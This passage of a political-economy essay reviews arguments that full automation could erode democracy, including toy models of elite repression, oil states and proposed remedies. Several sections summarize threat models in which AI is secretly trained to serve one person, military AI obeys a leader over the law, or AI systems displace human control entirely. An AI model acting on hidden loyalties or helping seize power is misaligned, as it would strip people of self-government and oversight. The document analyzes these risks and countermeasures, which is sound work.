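Garfinkel also expects elites to have more to lose from democracy. Without work, people would live on welfare payments or investments, and those who owned little might form a huge lower class. Demands for radical redistribution could become more common because incomes would be more unequal and wealth would have no visible connection to merit. Redistribution would also disrupt production less, since changing who owns a machine doesn't reduce its output. Elites would no longer benefit from paying for schools, because they would not need educated workers.

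This depends partly on who owns the machines and whether they can be moved. Boix thinks AI could become cheap enough for almost anyone to set up an automated business, which might spread ownership. He also expects digital know-how to be easy to move between countries. Owners who can leave have less to fear from voters, so they may be more willing to tolerate democracy. But an automated economy would also need many data centers and power plants, which are harder to move.

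In an automated version of the previous section's invented case, ten elites receive 90 of the 100 units of output, while 90 commoners receive 10. A successful revolt would still leave commoners with 60 and elites with nothing. For democracy to give commoners as much as a revolt, voters must set a flat tax of 62.5% and share the proceeds equally. Commoners then keep 3.75 of their own income and receive 56.25 from the tax, for a total of 60. Elites end up with 40.

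| Economy | Elites' income under democracy | Under repression costing 30% | Under repression costing 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 38 | 35 | 47.5 |
| Automated | 40 | 63 | 85.5 |

Either change is enough to make elites choose repression. In the industrial economy, they choose it once machines cut its cost from 30% of their income to 5%. In the automated economy, they choose it even at 30%, because democracy would cost them 50 and repression only 27. They would prefer democracy only if repression cost more than 55% of their income.

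These figures assume that a revolt would succeed. If failure left commoners with nothing, those with an income of 10 would gain on average from any revolt with more than a one in six chance of success. If elites paid enough welfare to raise commoners' income to 30, that chance would have to be more than one in two. Elites would still keep 70, and automated policing might permanently keep a revolt's chance of success below one in two. Elites could then stay in power by paying for a modest welfare state, without granting the vote.

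The calculation treats elites as a single group with one interest, and the army as something they can buy. But owners may fear one another or the ruler, as they do in Ansell and Samuels's theory, and somebody has to control the machines used for repression. The calculation also leaves out moral objections to using force and assumes that the economy stays the same size.

### Whether abundance would make elites more generous

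Garfinkel suggests in an endnote that automation could also help democracy by making everyone richer. If total wealth becomes enormous, having half of it may be almost as good as having all of it, so elites might mind redistribution less. Whether this works depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to them.

Economists often assume that well-being grows with the logarithm of wealth, so losing half of a fortune always lowers well-being by ln 2, or about 0.69 units, whether the fortune is a million dollars or a trillion. Under this assumption, growth alone would not soften the elites' resistance. It would do so only if well-being leveled off faster than the logarithm as wealth grew. For example, if well-being were −1/*w*, where *w* is wealth, then losing half their fortune would lower elites' well-being by a hundredth as much if they were a hundred times richer.

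Even this is not enough if repression costs only money. Elites in the automated economy keep 40 under democracy and 63 under repression. If both amounts were a hundred times larger, they would still prefer 6,300 to 4,000, however little they cared about the difference. Abundance changes their choice only if repression has another drawback that doesn't shrink as they grow richer, such as guilt or personal danger. Elites who want wealth for status or for power over rivals may never be satisfied.

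The historical record is more encouraging, since none of the 69 breakdowns of democracy that Boix counts between 1800 and 2007 happened in a country with an income above $10,000 per person. He also cites research covering all sovereign countries since 1900 in which high development cancels the harm that inequality does to democratic stability, supposedly because very rich people barely notice higher taxes. The record has weakened since 2007, as V-Dem no longer classed Hungary as a democracy by 2020. Nearly all the rich democracies in this record also needed large numbers of workers, so we can't tell from their survival whether wealth would protect democracy if workers weren't needed.

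### Rulers who live on oil

Oil states come closer to generating wealth without needing workers, because a government can earn a large income from oil with few employees. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. He found tentative support for three explanations. Oil governments tax little and spend generously, which reduces demands for a say in government. They can afford large security forces. And their people are less likely to move into the industrial and service jobs that might lead them to press for democracy.

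Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, so they compared each country with its own past, using data going back as far as 1800. They found no sign that greater reliance on resources made a country more authoritarian, and some of their results suggested the opposite. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the relationship changed in the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. They found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy after that change.

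That reply fits Garfinkel's argument fairly well, because the argument depends on whether rulers themselves collect income without relying on their people. But the reply bears mainly on whether dictatorships become democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, while Venezuela lost its democracy after decades of elections and oil wealth. Oil states also still need human soldiers, police and officials, so full automation could make rulers much less dependent on their people than oil does.

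### Whether existing democracies would last

The commenter who thought established democracies sustain themselves pointed to changes in norms, institutions and the role of the military. Garfinkel reasonably doubts that these changes could last for centuries without their original economic support, but elites in an established democracy would face a different choice from the one in the table. Voters would already control the government, so elites would have to overthrow or gradually weaken it, and they might fail.

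Suppose a failed coup would leave elites with nothing. In the industrial economy with costly repression, they have no reason to attempt one, since even success would leave them with 35 instead of 38. In the automated economy with cheap repression, they would be risking a certain 40 for a chance at 85.5. If they care only about their average income, a coup is worthwhile once its chance of success exceeds 47%.

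Abundance helps democracy more when elites are deciding whether to attempt a coup than when they are deciding whether to grant the vote. The richer they already are under democracy, the more they risk by trying to overthrow it. If wealth has logarithmic value and a failed coup leaves elites with 1 instead of nothing, they would need an 83% chance of success to justify the attempt. If the economy were a hundred times larger and failure still left them with 1, they would need 92%.

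Voters could also use their power before they lost it. Boix argues that elections push politicians to respond to economic shocks, for instance by retraining workers or blocking a technology. In a model from *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025), when wealth is more concentrated than labor income, voters choose less automation than a competitive market would produce. If votes were proportional to wealth, there might be too much automation. By Garfinkel's reasoning about incentives, though, a country that keeps paying unnecessary workers may fall behind its rivals. Wealthy people may also gain control of policy without abolishing elections. According to Boix, the richest 0.01% of American households gave 10 to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012.

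Garfinkel says that automating law enforcement and vote counting could make democratic institutions harder to tamper with, but could just as easily entrench a dictatorship. The effect would then depend largely on what kind of government a country had when it automated these jobs. According to V-Dem, most people now live in autocracies.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected that the essay doesn't explain why automation would lead to dictatorship instead of rule by a fairly large class of machine owners. Garfinkel's forecast covers both outcomes, since it concerns only the share of people living under a proper democracy, and neither would be one. The difference could still matter to people without property, because owners competing for office might offer them the vote to gain their support, much as parties once competed for women's support. Dai suggested one possible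 reason to expect dictatorship, which is that AI could greatly increase economies of scale and so favor a few very large organizations over many smaller ones.

Another commenter questioned whether people would still be in charge by the time all jobs were automated. The commenter argued that nursing and plumbing seem harder to automate than AI research, so machines might become better than people at running the world before they had taken over every job. If there were a short period in between, democracy might survive it because political systems can take a long time to change, even when others work better. Garfinkel agreed that he should have emphasized this more. He thought people could still largely govern themselves alongside AI that outperformed them, especially if the AI consisted of many separate services without goals of their own. But he accepted that his argument might apply only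 to a brief period, and that the length of that period probably mattered a great deal.

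## Other accounts of AI, lost bargaining power and authoritarian rule

Three years before Garfinkel's essay, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, warned that people who lose their economic value may also lose their political power. He called democracies "blips in history" and thought their success in the twentieth century depended on technological conditions that might not last. He wrote that the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutionaries were vital to the economy but had no political power, while many supporters of Brexit and Donald Trump in 2016 could vote but feared that the economy was ceasing to need them. Harari thought a "useless class" might emerge by 2050, whose members would find irrelevance much harder to fight than exploitation.

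Alex Lintz, writing on the EA Forum before Garfinkel, reached a similar conclusion from economic history. In the first half of the nineteenth century, British factories relied on unskilled workers, many of them children, and owners could easily replace anyone who went on strike. Wages barely grew, and the army could suppress riots. Workers gained bargaining power later in the century, when factory work required more skill. If this is right, having a job is not enough to give people leverage. Automation could weaken workers by making them easier to replace, long before it ends most work.

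Harari and Lintz mainly explain why ordinary people would become weaker. Garfinkel uses Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to argue that elites would also have more to lose from democracy. He gives a probability for his forecast, which makes it easier to argue with than a warning.

Harari's second argument is that AI might let dictatorships outcompete democracies even if everyone still had a job. Soviet planners could not process all the information they needed to run an economy, while democracies spread decisions among many people and companies. AI could let a government analyze everything in one place, and a state that ignored privacy would have more data to train it on. Events since 2018 give this argument little support so far, because American companies lead in AI and did not need a state database of citizens to get there.

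### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (*Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025) think that elites could lose their influence along with everyone else. They say people keep institutions working for them both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and as a side effect of being needed. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labor. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

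In their account, companies that insist on human decisions lose business to companies that let AI decide, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Once people expect machines to take over a profession, they stop training for it, which speeds up the change. Money flows to AI businesses, which can spend it on lobbying and shaping public opinion. None of this requires a plot or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

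People would start losing influence before machines do nearly everything. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise and then collapse, as they do in Garfinkel's bread-and-cheese economy. The collapse in their model comes shortly before full automation. If the model is accurate, voters would have the least reason to act while they still had the power to do so.

It is unclear who would end up ruling, and perhaps no human would. Politicians might still win elections but rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. In the worst case, the state would act only to preserve itself, and AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy. Garfinkel's definition of a proper democracy has a gap here, because a country with universal suffrage and an honest vote count would qualify even if its elected leaders decided almost nothing. His forecast also excludes futures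 in which people no longer largely govern themselves, so it doesn't cover the worst of these outcomes.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine stay closer to Garfinkel in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The title refers to the resource curse, the idea that rulers who get their income from oil neglect their people. Drago and Laine expect companies and governments that get their income from AI to do the same, because educating people and keeping them healthy would no longer be profitable. Companies would first stop hiring junior staff and then replace more senior people, until only the owners were left. Human owners and officials would rule. Drago and Laine differ from Garfinkel mainly in expecting this to take years or decades instead of centuries, and in emphasizing neglect more than repression.

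The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that accounts of gradual decline leave out the people who would resist it. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and that societies notice the decline. People also act on what they expect. Customers who think a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Workers who expect to lose their jobs could likewise strike, found parties or demand bans before machines replace them.

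This is a serious objection because those workers would still have their leverage at that point. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence the state and culture that people hoped to use against them, and that countries that held back could fall behind their rivals. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict, but not to expect ordinary people to win it.

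### Seizing power suddenly

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a much faster route to authoritarian rule in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. AI that could replace soldiers and officials would make their cooperation unnecessary.

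Davidson and his co-authors are most worried about three situations. A head of government could deploy military AI that obeys him instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly train systems to serve that person, and those systems could later spread through the army and the civil service. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Power would end up with one person or a small group, perhaps a president, a general or the head of an AI company.

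A coup of this kind needs much less automation than Garfinkel's argument does. Machines would have to replace the people who could stop the coup, but other workers, such as bakers and nurses, could keep their jobs. The coup also doesn't require elites as a class to turn against democracy. Most rich people might prefer to keep democracy, and might lose their own property to the new ruler. But a ruler whose economy still ran on human labor would remain exposed to strikes, so he would be safest if full automation soon followed.

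### Making a regime permanent

Under Garfinkel's forecast, democracy could decline and later return. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever human minds can) could make a regime last for millions of years or longer.

Regimes usually change because leaders die, successors want different things, officials drift from their instructions, or outsiders defeat them. A regime run by AI could avoid all of these. Its founders would store a detailed record of their values, possibly as a digital mind that other systems could consult when a case was unclear. They would keep many copies in different places and compare them regularly, so they could restore a damaged copy from the others. AI systems that shared those values would staff the government and the army, and would not age or retire. The regime would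 also need enough power to defeat any rival.

Lock-in requires more automation than the other accounts, and developers must be able to give AI precise, lasting goals. The founders' values would govern even after the founders had died. Those values need not be dictatorial, since a democracy could use the same methods to protect elections or minority rights. If lock-in is possible, the type of government in place when it happens matters far more than how common each type was in the past.

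### A review of the evidence

In *Tearing at the Seams*, Moritz von Knebel (2026) uses research on why democracies arose and survived to ask which of the causes automation would remove. He groups the existing theories, looks at the evidence for each and compares them with forecasts about AI. He gives no search terms or rules for choosing studies, so other researchers could not easily check whether he missed contrary evidence. He also concentrates on transitions that rulers initiated or assisted, and largely leaves out factors such as a country's past experience of political pluralism and whether its neighbors were democracies.

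Von Knebel finds two plausible routes to dictatorship, one economic and one military, and both resemble Garfinkel's argument. The economic route adds a vicious circle: elites who have more to lose from redistribution work harder to block it, and inequality grows further. These elites might still provide basic services, as the Gulf monarchies do, and he suspects such regimes could be the most stable dictatorships because they would be fairly popular. On the military route, smaller armies and cheaper repression could lead to dictatorship. He considers the economic route the greater threat.

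Von Knebel adds that democracies have survived partly because they performed better than their rivals. One study he cites found that becoming a democracy raises GDP per person by about 20%, and democracies have also tended to win their wars. If machines did the inventing and the fighting, these advantages could disappear. That would threaten democracy even in countries whose elites were content with it. But he also reports that researchers disagree about whether democracies are more innovative, and that democracies may win more wars because they choose them more carefully. Automation would not obviously remove that advantage.

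Von Knebel's most important disagreement with Garfinkel is that he thinks fear of revolt was probably not the main reason for the rise of democracy. His evidence is weak. It is mostly the finding that countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic, along with the example of Libya, where people had 15.5 guns per 100 inhabitants in 2007 but still needed NATO's air force to overthrow Muammar al-Qaddafi. Gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat of revolt, because crowds and general strikes can threaten a government without many guns. Von Knebel himself quotes Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, as wanting "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Aidt and Jensen's results on foreign revolutions are a much more direct test of the theory, and they support it.

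Even if von Knebel were right about revolt, Garfinkel's conclusion would not change much. The alternatives he prefers are that rulers needed soldiers and educated workers, and automation would remove those needs too. However, he mentions that cheap autonomous weapons might spread to private groups, which would make governments afraid of their citizens again, though also of terrorists.

### The view from an AI company

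Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has come to share much of this concern, though his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* was fairly hopeful. In it, he saw no strong reason to think that AI would favor democracy by itself, but thought it might if democracies controlled the most powerful systems. He imagined an AI adviser that dictators could not block, with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Such an adviser would make protest more effective, whereas Garfinkel expects automation to make protest useless.

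A reader on the discussion site Tildes reported finding Garfinkel's essay through Amodei's. The link may be in Amodei's passing remark that some researchers expect a growing underclass to undermine democracy. He makes the remark while discussing people who refuse to use AI, so it isn't an endorsement of Garfinkel's whole argument.

By January 2026 Amodei was making a very similar argument himself. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the whole population, and that its "implicit social contract" may stop working without that need. He compares today's fortunes with that of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, which equalled about 2% of American GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion. Amodei can imagine AI and chip companies worth about $30 trillion, which would create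 personal fortunes in the trillions.

The comparison shows how concentrated wealth has become, but American democracy survived Rockefeller's fortune. The Supreme Court broke up his company, Standard Oil, in 1911, and Congress introduced a lasting income tax two years later. But industrialists then needed millions of workers, who could vote and strike. The precedent is reassuring about large fortunes in general, but much less so about those that require hardly any workers.

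Amodei also fears that a handful of people could control an army of drones without needing anyone else to carry out their orders. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the greatest danger, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies. He admits that it is awkward for him to assess AI companies. Arming democracies with AI, as he wants to do, also creates the risk that Davidson and his co-authors describe, since a government could turn the same weapons on its own people.

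### Whether institutions can hold by themselves

All these accounts assume that political power eventually follows economic and military power. One reason to doubt this is that the same technology can have different political effects in different societies. *How AI Is Political* borrows a distinction from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Some technologies, such as roads, can help most people or keep some of them down, depending on how a society builds them. Others, such as atomic energy, more or less require a powerful elite to run them. The essay puts AI in the same group as roads and concludes that AI could greatly strengthen democracy, but only if people make the effort.

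Garfinkel could accept this about today's AI and still think that full automation is more like atomic energy. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* replies that we should ask which material conditions give courts and elections their power. A judge's ruling stops a president because officials and soldiers follow it. If machines replaced them, the ruling would stop the president only if the machines followed it.

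Institutions would still matter, because they would help determine who controls the machines. But their recent record is not encouraging. Von Knebel cites a study which found that only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once they have begun to move toward autocracy, and that was in countries that still needed human workers, soldiers and officials.

### Taxes, ownership and limits on force

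Most proposals would have voters tax the income from AI, own part of it, or restrict automated force while they still have the bargaining power to do so.

Amodei favors progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies. He tells billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". This is a milder form of Acemoglu and Robinson's threat of revolt, and it works only while the public has some power. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government depends on its citizens when it is funded by taxes on their work, and that this dependence reverses when citizens live on government payments. Taxing AI and sharing the proceeds would protect people's incomes while giving the state more power over them.

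The same problem arises if AI systems distribute the resources, because people could be rich without having any influence. *Machines of Loving Grace* suggests that AI systems might hand out resources to people in a future economy, and the blog post *All Watched Over* (2026) connects its title with the image of a benevolent AI dictator.

Ownership might give people a stronger position. In his later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone investments of their own, as an alternative to a basic income. Harari wanted to regulate the ownership of data, which he expected to become the most important asset, but admitted that nobody had much experience of doing so. Drago and Laine want to spread AI itself by developing tools that make individuals more productive and that people can control themselves.

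Other proposals would limit what governments can do with AI. In the later essay, Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and letting a court or legal panel hold an "off switch" for those that defend the country. He would also stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check it for secret loyalties, and avoid giving one small group sole access to the best systems.

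The previous section's invented automated economy shows how these remedies interact. Elites receive 90 of the 100 units of output, and democratic taxes leave them with 40. If capital accounts instead raise commoners' income before tax from 10 to 50, a 25% tax with the revenue shared equally is enough to bring commoners to 60, again leaving elites with 40. As before, a failed coup leaves elites with nothing, and they attempt one only if it would raise their average income. Limits on force are assumed to raise the cost of repression from 5% to 30% of elites' income.

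| Remedy | Elites' income under democracy | After a successful coup | Chance of success that makes a coup worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation only | 40 | 85.5 | over 47% |
| Taxation and limits on force | 40 | 63 | over 63% |
| Broad ownership, if elites can't seize the shares | 40 | 47.5 | over 84% |
| Broad ownership, if elites seize 40 units of income | 40 | 85.5 | over 47% |
| Broad ownership that elites can't seize, and limits on force | 40 | 35 | never worthwhile |

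Taxation protects democracy least, because elites could keep all the money by abolishing democracy. Broad ownership greatly reduces that temptation, but only if property rights survive the coup. Someone who controlled an automated army could take the shares, and ownership would then protect people no better than taxation does. Limits on force are therefore the most important remedy, especially since they could also make a coup less likely to succeed, an effect the table doesn't include.

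These limits are also the hardest to maintain. A legal ban does little against a leader who is prepared to break the law, so the limits would have to be built into the weapons and the chain of command. Governments would have to accept them while competing with other states that might not. They would also have to act before machines replace the soldiers and police who can still refuse an order, which could happen well before most people lose their jobs.
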